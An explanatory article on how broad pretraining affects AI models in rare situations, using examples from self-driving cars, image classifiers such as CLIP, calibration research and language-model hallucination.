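# Does broad pretraining make AI models better or worse in rare situations?

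## What pretraining is and what counts as a rare situation

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building most modern AI models. Developers train a model on a large and varied body of text, images, video or sound, with no single job in mind, then adapt it to particular work such as answering questions, reading X-rays or driving a car. An older approach, still common, is to train a separate model for each job using only data collected for that job.

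A model without broad pretraining has little to draw on when it meets a situation that its training data didn't cover. Supporters of broad pretraining expect it to help in these cases, while critics expect it to produce plausible mistakes that the model states confidently. Both can be right about the same model, because how often it is right in rare situations, compared with some alternative, is a separate question from whether users can tell from its output when it is likely to be wrong.

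### The stages of training

Horses sometimes get onto motorways. *Driver and two horses killed in early-morning motorway collisions* (Jones, 2026) reported that two cars and two horses collided on the M18 near Doncaster on 13 November 2026, killing a driver and both horses. Horse & Hound's *Loose horses on motorways* reported that staff of Highways England, which then ran England's motorways, dealt with about 120 horse incidents on them a year, out of about 4,500 involving animals. *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain, 2025* puts motorway traffic at 71.9 billion vehicle miles, which gives roughly one horse incident for every 600 million vehicle miles. This ratio is only approximate because the two figures come from different years, the traffic count includes Scotland and Wales, and several vehicles may pass the same horse. Even so, a company could easily record tens of millions of miles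 of motorway driving without a horse incident.

Suppose a driving model meets such a horse. Its training began with random weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusted those weights after each mistake the model made on a simple task, which for text is usually to predict the next word from the words before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A dataset that size contains images of horses in fields, at races and in paintings, and plenty of text about how they bolt when frightened. The result is a base model, which might finish a sentence about horses but cannot drive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models are generally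 not yet suited to practical use.

The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller dataset for the job, in this case recordings of roads paired with what a good driver did. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the model begins with whatever it learned about horses during pretraining. Each adjustment towards the driving data may erase some of that knowledge, a loss that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

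Developers of language models usually use "post-training" to mean the work that turns a base model into an assistant. They show the model examples of good answers, collect people's ratings, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. (Usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts fine-tuning as part of post-training.) Driving models can go through similar steps. The robotaxi company Waymo uses reinforcement learning in simulation to train its driving software, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). That software includes a vision-language model, which can describe and answer questions about what the cameras show. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data.

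### Three kinds of rare situation

A pretrained model has learned from at least two datasets, so a situation can be rare in one and common in another. A loose horse, for example, can be rare in all of them, some of them or none, depending on what the sensors record and how much of the scene matters.

The first case is a horse in plain view of a camera, which is absent from the driving data but common in the pretraining data. The hopeful prediction is that pretraining will help the model respond correctly. The driving data includes a dog or a deer running into the road and the driver braking. If the pretrained model represents a horse as something similar, it should brake for the horse too, even with no horses in the fine-tuning set. Waymo makes a similar claim about a burning vehicle. The lanes around it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round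 or take another route. *Contextures* (2025) makes a stronger, more general claim, that pretraining sets are so large that a test case is very unlikely to be missing from them. If so, even an out-of-support shift, which brings inputs the job's own data could not reasonably have contained, may be only an in-support shift for the pretrained model, meaning a change in how often familiar kinds of input occur.

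Sceptics reply that a model may have learned about horses and still fail to use that knowledge at motorway speed, perhaps because fine-tuning erased it or because it reaches the part of the system that steers too late. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives some support to both sides. It reports that vision-language models provide useful hints in situations "far outside" the standard training data, but that they work too slowly to steer a car from moment to moment and, used alone, are too poor at judging where things are. Waymo therefore runs them beside a faster system. Waymo is describing its own design and gives no measured comparison, so the report is better evidence of what its engineers expect than of how much pretraining helps.

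The same horse recorded by lidar is rare in both datasets. Lidar measures distance with laser light and returns a cloud of points, in a form particular to each company's hardware. Few web pages contain anything like it, and the driving data contain no horse. Optimists expect broad training to have produced patterns general enough for the model to recognize that something large is moving in the lane. Pessimists expect the model to mistake the horse for the most similar familiar object. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 398*, dated August 2022, concerns a video in which the display of a Tesla on Autopilot appears to show a horse-drawn carriage as a truck, a car and a person. Nothing in the record links the error to pretraining, but a series of plausible wrong labels is the kind of failure pessimists expect.

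This prediction is hard to test because the tester has to be sure that the pretraining data lacked the thing in question. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed drawings and other renditions from a web-scale image collection, and concluded that training on the full web "merely creates the illusion" of coping with new styles, because the models had already seen those styles. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) instead introduced six distortions meant to be new even to web-scale models. The distortions were hard for current models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. The illusion is harmless to a passenger as long as the web has plenty of images of horses, but it becomes a problem when someone treats success with horses as evidence about an object the web lacks.

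The remaining possibility is a new combination of familiar parts. Horses are familiar and so are motorways, but a horse standing in the middle lane at night may appear in neither dataset. A model that represents the parts separately ought to be able to put them together, and there is some support for this. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, a study of simple pictures, tested models on combinations of properties left out of training. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that accuracy rose with the number of different values each property took, even when the number of combinations shown per value stayed the same. This held for pretrained models and for models trained from scratch. With photographs of everyday objects, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) linked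 success on unseen combinations to how often the separate objects occur in pretraining. (CLIP is a model pretrained on images and their captions.)

The sceptical literature on combinations is older and larger. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 1998 to 2025 in which neural networks did badly on new combinations. For instance, networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it appeared as the object. The two sets of findings may be compatible, since variety helped in the picture experiments and these networks had seen "hedgehog" in only one role. If so, a model's chances of handling the horse correctly depend on how many different settings the training data show horses in, as well as on how many horses there are.

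### Confidence, and how an average hides the rare cases

A model that is often wrong about horses can still be fairly safe if it signals when it is unsure. The car can slow down when the model rates "horse" and "shadow" as equally likely. This depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a fraction p of the predictions a calibrated model makes with confidence p are correct. For example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since a model that is right only 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

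A language model's confidence can be measured from the probability it assigns to each word it produces, the percentage it states when asked, or whether it hedges or declines to answer. These signals can disagree, so researchers have to specify which one they use. The usual summary figure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

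That averaging is where rare cases disappear. Imagine a model that faces 10,000 cases, 100 of them rare, and reports 95% confidence every time.

| Cases | Number | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,900 | 95% | 9,405 | 95% | 0 points |
| Rare | 100 | 95% | 40 | 40% | 55 points |
| All | 10,000 | 95% | 9,445 | 94.45% | 0.55 points |

The bottom row shows that the model is almost perfectly calibrated overall, but the rare cases, 1% of the total, produce 60 of its 555 errors. Filtering by confidence cannot catch those 60, because the model reports 95% confidence on every case. If it had reported 40% on the rare cases, its accuracy would be unchanged, but a rule to hand over anything below 50% would have sent all 100 rare cases to a person. A slightly higher accuracy on the common cases would have hidden the problem completely, because with 9,460 of them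 right, about half a point better than the model reported, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy would have been exactly zero.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method for finding such pockets when nobody has labelled them in advance. It scores each prediction as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, subtracts the model's confidence, and averages the result over inputs that behave alike. A negative average means overconfidence; for the rare cases in the table it would be −0.55. In a synthetic test with one overconfident cluster, one underconfident and one accurate, the overall diagram looked nearly calibrated, but the method's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, hidden pockets were common though not universal. The method is limited in rare situations because it averages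 over neighbouring inputs, and its estimates get noisier when there are fewer of them.

Hidden pockets of poor calibration can also do harm outside synthetic data. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022), a clinical model trained on all patients together, without labels for hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen), was much less well calibrated for patients who had it. At some decision thresholds, using the model for these patients was worse than having no model. A more cautious threshold effectively removed the harm, but checking the group required knowing that it existed. For many language models, even overall calibration is unreported. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models.

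### Why rare cases are hard to test

One remedy is to test the rare cases separately, but this takes a lot of data. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance first falls below 5% at 299 trials, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. A tester who sees no failures in about 300 trials can therefore conclude with 95% statistical confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials in total to reach the same conclusion.

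Those are trials of the rare situation itself, which is a small part of what a car records. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for the long tail, the many kinds of scene that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of trouble. Automated filters kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03%. If a situation arises in 0.03% of cases, collecting 300 examples of it takes about a million cases. But the 0.03% covers eleven categories, only one of which is for animals and other objects on the road. A situation that makes up a hundredth of that long tail would need about 100 million cases. A developer who changes the model substantially also can't assume that the old result still holds.

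Testers can shorten the wait by collecting rare scenes on purpose, as Xu and colleagues did. Their test set has 1,505 driving segments, an average of about 137 per category, so even a perfect score in a typical category would not show that the failure rate is below 1%. Such a collection also includes only the kinds of scenes its builders searched for.

Simulation is the other way to get around the shortage. Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos, to generate road scenes with elephants, lions and a Texas longhorn. According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from the road data their companies collect, and so from limited experience. A pretrained simulator could generate as many scenes with loose horses as a tester wants. But the way those horses look and move also comes from pretraining, and if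 the simulator's videos have the same gaps as the driving model's data, the test may miss the errors it is meant to find. Waymo's announcement includes examples but no measurements of how closely they match real encounters.

### Better or worse than what

Even with enough test cases, judging whether pretraining makes a model better requires a baseline. The cleanest baseline is the same model trained on the same driving data without pretraining, because any difference then comes from pretraining. But few buyers care about this comparison, since the unpretrained model may never have been a serious candidate.

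The practical alternative to a pretrained model is often a specialist tool. For the horse, that might be a detector that uses lidar to register a solid object in the lane and brakes without identifying it. Such a tool could handle horses better than a pretrained model but be useless for interpreting a police officer's hand signals. Because the two differ in design, sensors and data, we can't learn much about the effect of pretraining by comparing them.

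Comparing a large pretrained model with a smaller one does not by itself show the effect of broad pretraining, because both may have had it. The comparison still matters in practice. Waymo trains models that are too large to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. It says the smaller models keep the superior performance, but an average over ordinary driving cannot show whether they keep it in rare situations, such as encountering a horse.

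Self-driving cars can also be compared with the people who would otherwise be driving, and Waymo reports a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries relative to human drivers. This is a strong result for driving as a whole, but it doesn't show how the cars and people compare in any one rare situation, such as a horse on the road in the dark, which people also hit.

Whether pretraining looks helpful can depend on the baseline and the measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, out of 100 loose horses, a car stops for 70 with a pretrained model, 40 with the same model without pretraining, 90 with a lidar detector and 80 with an attentive person driving. Pretraining has improved the model by 30 percentage points, but the model still does worse than the lidar detector and the person. Suppose also that the unpretrained model signals low confidence in 50 of its 60 failures,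 so that the car slows down, while the pretrained model does so in only 5 of its 30. Pretraining then halves the model's failures but raises the number that come without warning from 10 to 25.

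## Image classifiers shown unfamiliar kinds of picture

An image classifier assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers can train many such models, with and without pretraining, and compare them. The usual job is to sort photographs from ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, into 1,000 categories such as drakes, rocking chairs and payphones. Several teams have built test sets that show the same categories as sketches, as paintings or from odd angles, for instance. A sketch of a payphone is a rare situation for a model whose training data for this job contain only photographs.

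### An early dispute over accuracy and confidence

In 2018 Kaiming He and two colleagues argued that pretraining mainly saves time. Models they trained from scratch for long enough caught up with pretrained ones, even with a tenth of the usual data. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) accepted this for ordinary accuracy but argued in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pretraining improves other things. They pretrained networks on shrunken ImageNet images, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They compared these networks with others trained on CIFAR alone.

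One of their experiments made some CIFAR-10 categories rare, leaving 5,000 training images in the most common category and only 250 in the rarest. In the most uneven version, the network trained from scratch misclassified 26.0% of test images from the smaller categories. A method designed for uneven data cut this to 21.7%, and pretraining cut it to 8.8%. Removing 153 related categories from the pretraining data raised the total error rate by only 2.1%, so the gain didn't depend on pretraining with the same kinds of object.

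Pretraining also made the networks' confidence match their accuracy more closely. On CIFAR-100 the typical gap between the two fell from 13.3% to 3.6%, and it at least halved on all three datasets in the study. These figures are averages over ordinary test images, so they could hide overconfidence on a small group of images.

A separate test used images that belonged to none of the categories, such as textures, scenes and random noise. It measured how often a network was less confident about one of these images than about an ordinary one. With pretraining, this rate rose from 69.4% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100, but only from 71.8% to 73.9% on a third dataset, Tiny ImageNet. This is direct evidence that pretraining can make low confidence a better warning sign. But every answer the network could give to these images was wrong, so the test doesn't show how confident it would be about a familiar object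 in an unfamiliar form.

### CLIP and effective robustness

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. In training, CLIP had to pick the text that belonged to a given image from 32,768 candidates. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier by listing category names, and the model picks the description that fits the image best, such as "a photo of a dog". Researchers call this zero-shot use because it needs no training examples for the job. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known ImageNet model, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

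CLIP also lost less accuracy on altered test sets. One of these, ImageNet-V2, is a new set of photographs whose makers repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

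Comparing such losses directly can mislead, because models that do better on ordinary images usually do better on altered ones too. Researchers therefore plot many baseline models, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and altered accuracy on the other. The points fall close to a straight line (after a rescaling that stretches the ends of the percentage scale). Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

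effective robustness = accuracy on altered images − accuracy the line predicts from ordinary images

Suppose baseline models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNet-V2. A new model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNet-V2 has an effective robustness of 6 points. Another new model scores 85% and 73%, but its effective robustness is zero if the trend among baseline models predicts 73% at that ImageNet accuracy. The measure separates a particular ability to cope with changed images from better classification in general. People who rely on a classifier benefit from either, so pretraining can be useful even when effective robustness is zero.

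Effective robustness can also make a poor model look better than it is. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred wordings of CLIP's category descriptions, and some raised its effective robustness. But those wordings also lowered its accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had much the same effect on the measure.

OpenAI explained CLIP's advantage by comparing ordinary ImageNet models to a student who revises only from past exam papers. To test this explanation, its researchers fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other datasets didn't improve.

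*Interpreting CLIP* also places the zero-shot models well above the baseline, averaged over five altered test sets. <!-- -->

All five test sets in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) contain real pictures that differ from ImageNet's in style, viewpoint or source. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed that CLIP was more robust than standard ImageNet models to these natural changes, but found that it was generally no more robust on the rest of the benchmark.

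Zero-shot use also introduces a different kind of error, because CLIP chooses only among the names the user supplies. A picture that fits none of them still gets one, unless the developer adds a way for the model to abstain. OpenAI gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of names that included race labels and words such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3% of people aged 20 or under into these offensive categories. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the share fell to about 8.7%.

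### Large gains on sketches and almost none on new photographs

Most developers fine-tune a pretrained model for their job, which makes its robustness less predictable. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) fitted a baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. They measured how far 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, exceeded that baseline, a quantity called effective robustness. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. On ImageNet-V2 the highest effective robustness among the 55 was 1.80%, although the largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

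CLIP's loss on the same test set was much smaller, but OpenAI's models were used zero-shot, whereas these had been trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. One proposed reason is that adjusting every weight distorts the features learned in pretraining. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) examines this explanation by measuring how much fine-tuning changes which parts of a picture CLIP's image encoder attends to.

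A developer can keep more of the robustness by not fine-tuning the model or by retraining only its last layer, but this usually gives lower accuracy on familiar kinds of picture than full fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models can sometimes avoid that loss.

The same 55 models did well on sketches and badly on new photographs, which fine-tuning doesn't explain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trace the difference to two reasons a model can fail. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs is trained on photographs that show 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. If most cats in the test are outdoors, the model may call them dogs, even though its training data included outdoor cats. This is an in-support shift, since only the frequencies have changed. If the training photographs were all taken by day and the test photographs at night, the shift is out-of-support,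 and the model has to extrapolate. They hypothesize that pretraining helps with extrapolation but does little about misleading frequencies.

### Why the starting weights matter only for new inputs

The hypothesis comes from a theorem about logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. The model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means one label and a negative score the other, and scores further from zero mean higher confidence. The theorem states where the weights end up after fine-tuning by gradient descent, which reduces the error on the job's data in small steps:

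final weights = a part fixed by the job's data + the part of the starting weights that lies outside the data

The second part is the component of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every training input, which is what "outside the data" means here.

An example with two features shows this. Let x1 describe an animal's shape and x2 the amount of night-time darkness, and let x2 be zero in every training photograph. Each training example changes each weight in proportion to the value of that weight's feature, so the weight on x2 stays at its starting value. (If x2 were 1 in every photograph, each example would change its weight.) The weight on x1 settles at the same value wherever it starts, because only one value minimizes the training error. Suppose that value is 2.

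A daytime animal at (0.5, 0) and a night-time one at (0.5, 2) should both get the positive label. The daytime score is 2 × 0.5 = 1 regardless of the starting weight on x2. The night-time score is 1 plus twice that starting weight. The standard logistic formula converts each score into a probability that the label is positive.

| Starting weight on x2 | Daytime score | Probability of positive | Night-time score | Probability of positive |
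|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (helpful pretraining) | 1 | 73% | 4 | 98% |
| 0.1 (small random start) | 1 | 73% | 1.2 | 77% |
| −1.5 (harmful pretraining) | 1 | 73% | −2 | 12% |

In this example, the three models behave identically on daytime photographs. At night, darkness has little effect on the randomly started model, which gives the correct answer with moderate confidence. Helpful pretraining makes the model more confident in the correct answer, while harmful pretraining makes it 88% confident in a wrong one. The job's own data can neither reveal nor correct this error because it contains only daytime photographs.

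Pretraining can also give real networks a harmful starting point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Salman and colleagues with a model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis-ball category, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which doesn't. The fine-tuned model remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in a picture, whereas a model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not. The pretrained model would therefore be less robust than the other if tennis balls started to appear in the pictures being classified.

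The theorem covers only linear models. It assumes a suitable step size and an error that has a minimum, which rules out data that the model can separate perfectly. A deep network builds its own features, and fine-tuning changes them, so fine-tuning on daytime photographs can alter how the network responds to night-time ones. For image classifiers, the theorem's result is therefore only a prediction that needs testing.

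### Testing the prediction on real networks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first tested it with four artificial changes to ImageNet. They trained one type of network from scratch as a baseline, then fine-tuned two pretrained versions of it, CLIP and AugReg, in up to three ways each.

| Change | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint (in-support) | Half have a colour tied to their category, half a random colour | All have a random colour | Close to zero |
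| Category frequencies (in-support) | 500 categories supply 20% of the images | The same 500 supply 80% | Close to zero |
| New tint (out-of-support) | No added colour | All have a random colour | Substantial |
| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The second row is compatible with the large gains that Hendrycks and colleagues found on rare categories, because the two results use different measures. Hendrycks and colleagues compared error rates directly, and their pretrained network was also much better overall (8.0% total error against 23.7%). Effective robustness subtracts any improvement that the model's ordinary accuracy would predict. Pretraining can therefore make a model right more often about rare categories without giving it any special resistance to a change in how common they are.

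The boundary between the two kinds of shift is also not sharp. When the researchers tied the tint to the category in 90% of training images instead of half, the pretrained models gained some effective robustness. Only a tenth of the images broke the pattern, and pretraining may have helped the models learn more from them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point to a similar result for language models, which generalised better from a small number of counterexamples after pretraining. Many rare situations likewise have a few examples in the job's data rather than none.

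Natural test sets mix familiar and unfamiliar pictures. To separate them, the researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from the test pictures, and used its output to estimate how likely each test picture was to have come from ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions, pretraining helped far more with the unfamiliar pictures than with the familiar ones. The difference remained large after the researchers adjusted for the pictures' difficulty.

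However, only 162 of the roughly 51,000 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 renditions counted as familiar, so there is little evidence about familiar pictures. The sorting also relied on a version of CLIP, one of the kinds of model being tested. On ImageNet-V2, pretraining helped little even with the 8,080 photographs that counted as unfamiliar. The researchers suggest that these photographs are harder but don't require extrapolation. If so, pretraining won't necessarily help with pictures labelled "out-of-support". All these experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the pretrained models were also better at signalling their errors.

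### Spurious correlations and 64 edited faces

The indoor cats and the tinted images both involve a spurious correlation, a pattern that links a feature to the right answer in the training data but doesn't hold elsewhere. A model that relies on it does well on average but badly on cases where the pattern fails. Those cases are often rare, and pretraining alone seems to help little with them.

In CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model learning to recognise blond hair can gain accuracy by using gender as a clue. Doing so lowers its accuracy mainly on blond men. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of a model's accuracies on blond women, other women, blond men and other men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on CelebA, and these had high overall accuracy but very low worst-group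 accuracy. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust.

The researchers then replaced the training data with pairs of photographs of women. Each pair contained an original and a copy in which an image-editing model had changed only the hair colour, from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. Age, hairstyle and everything else except hair colour were therefore equally common in the blond and non-blond images. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on just 64 of these images gave high accuracy, and made the model more robust than fine-tuning on all of CelebA did.

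The 64 images included no men, so the model had to extrapolate from women to men. The pretrained model did this better than models trained from scratch on the same kind of data. The models trained from scratch also became more robust, but they needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy. Editing the data removed the misleading clue, while pretraining supplied the variety.

Satellite photographs gave a similar result. Models trained on images from 2002 to 2012 classified images from 2016 and 2017, and were scored on their accuracy in the region of the world where they did worst. Pretraining improved this score, as did retraining the last layer on data balanced between regions, and combining the two improved it more than either did alone. The two methods also corrected errors on largely different images, as we would expect if pretraining deals with new conditions and retraining deals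 with bias.

If a driving system's camera model has learned to associate horses only with fields, a larger pretrained model is unlikely to fix this while the system's own driving data still contain that pattern. The developer may get more improvement by collecting a small set of pictures of horses in other places, provided that someone has noticed the pattern.

### Why CLIP copes with unfamiliar pictures

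CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might explain its robustness. Fang and colleagues tested five: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text when classifying, and the contrastive training method, which teaches the model to represent matching items similarly and others differently.

Earlier studies had found that training on a random sample of the same data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line, so the number of training images alone doesn't change effective robustness. To isolate the role of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one set of models on the photographs with this text, and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. Both sets of models fell along roughly the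 same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP.

They then ran an experiment with 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They pretrained a network on the images without the captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11.4% of images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet category name, using that name as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the altered sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness, which left the kind of images as the main cause. On this account, text matters indirectly, because captions let developers use varied images from the web without paying people to label them.

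The images in that experiment were divided very unevenly among categories, with 280,351 in one and a single image in another. Robustness evidently doesn't require pretraining data that cover every category equally, although an average over categories can't show how the network did on the one with a single image.

Adding training images can make a model less robust if they come from a collection that produces less robust models. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) describes a result by Nguyen and colleagues, who mixed image collections from different sources. A model trained on the mixture had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source separately.

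The web contains many sketches, so CLIP may have trained on pictures almost identical to the test images, which would make its success much less impressive. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch images in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train an open version of CLIP. ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION to as much as 69% on those with a near-copy.

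To test how much CLIP's accuracy depended on training images that resembled the test pictures, researchers removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test picture than any image in ImageNet's training set was. They then retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some test sets, but only marginally overall, so close matches to the test pictures explain a small part of CLIP's performance.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reached a less favourable conclusion, but it removed drawings and other renditions as a whole from the training data. Removing only the closest matches to particular test sketches leaves CLIP many other sketches from which to learn how drawings represent objects. Together, the results suggest that CLIP needs to have seen a style but not the particular picture. For the horse on the motorway, pretraining might have to include pictures of the same visual kind, such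 as animals in headlights, but would not have to include that scene.

In OpenAI's own tests, CLIP could read printed and digital text in images but scored only 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on which people score 99.75%. OpenAI presents this as a case of poor generalisation to images that the pretraining data didn't cover. Specialist models had done better on MNIST for years, so a broadly pretrained model can be worse than a small specialist at a task that looks trivial.

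Mayilvahanan and colleagues also discarded much of LAION, keeping only the 100 million images most similar to six common test sets. CLIP trained on these roughly matched a model trained on twice as many. Using fewer images saves computing, but benchmarks can fail to measure the value of unusual images. Images that don't improve results on six popular tests could still be needed in a rare situation that those tests don't cover.

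Recent work points to causes in addition to training data. *CLIMP* (2026) replaced CLIP's usual image network, a transformer, with a newer design called Mamba. On one altered test set, ImageNet-O, the new models beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data, which the paper presents as evidence that architecture can matter more than the amount of data. This is compatible with the findings of Fang and colleagues, who ruled out the amount of data as the cause and credited the kind of images. When both designs trained on the same data, the better Mamba model led the best transformer by an average of 2.0 percentage points over five altered sets, though the transformer did better on two of them. These are plain accuracies, so part of the lead may come from the Mamba model being a better classifier in general.

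*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that adding random noise to images made fine-tuned CLIP models drop in the rankings relative to models pretrained on labelled images. Earlier studies had attributed such weaknesses to CLIP's pretraining data or training schedule. Here the main cause was a set of constants that rescale each image's colours before it enters the network. Replacing CLIP's constants with those of another model family made CLIP more resistant to noise, and giving other models less suitable constants made them more vulnerable.

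## Language models given facts and tasks that are rare in their training text

CLIP's training data included many sketches from the web before anyone tested it on sketches. A language model can face a harder kind of rare situation, where it is asked about a fact that its pretraining text mentions only once or not at all. Because its answers aren't limited to a fixed list of categories, it can respond with an invented date, name or event that sounds true. Researchers call these inventions hallucinations.

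### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to connect a model's answers to counts in its training text. They asked trivia questions with short answers, such as where the poet Dante was born. For each question, they used software to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject (Dante) and the answer (Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

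The document counts are rough. The researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer. The pattern isn't explained by questions about obscure subjects being harder, because people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

To test whether the relevant documents caused the accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of C4, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on questions that had few, because the original model already did badly on those. Pretraining had therefore helped very little with rare facts, though it had helped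 a great deal with well-documented ones.

### Why a model that fits its text well still produces falsehoods

When asked for the birthday of someone they have no information about, language models often give a date instead of declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to pretraining. They show that a model that closely matches its training text will generate errors even if the text contains none.

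Their argument starts from an easier job. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the same source as the training text and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random. The job is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and a tester can label a statement valid when its probability is above a cut-off. The number of labelling mistakes then sets a minimum for the number of falsehoods the model generates:

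err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") when the cut-off is 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the source text.

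The model can mislabel a statement in two ways. If it labels a falsehood valid, it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it sometimes generates that falsehood. If it labels a true statement invalid, it gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. Suppose true statements below this cut-off make up 30% of the source text. A model with δ = 0 also generates statements below the cut-off 30% of the time. The true ones together account for at most |V|/|E| of its output, so the rest of that 30% must be falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because true statements and falsehoods each make up half of the statements being labeled.

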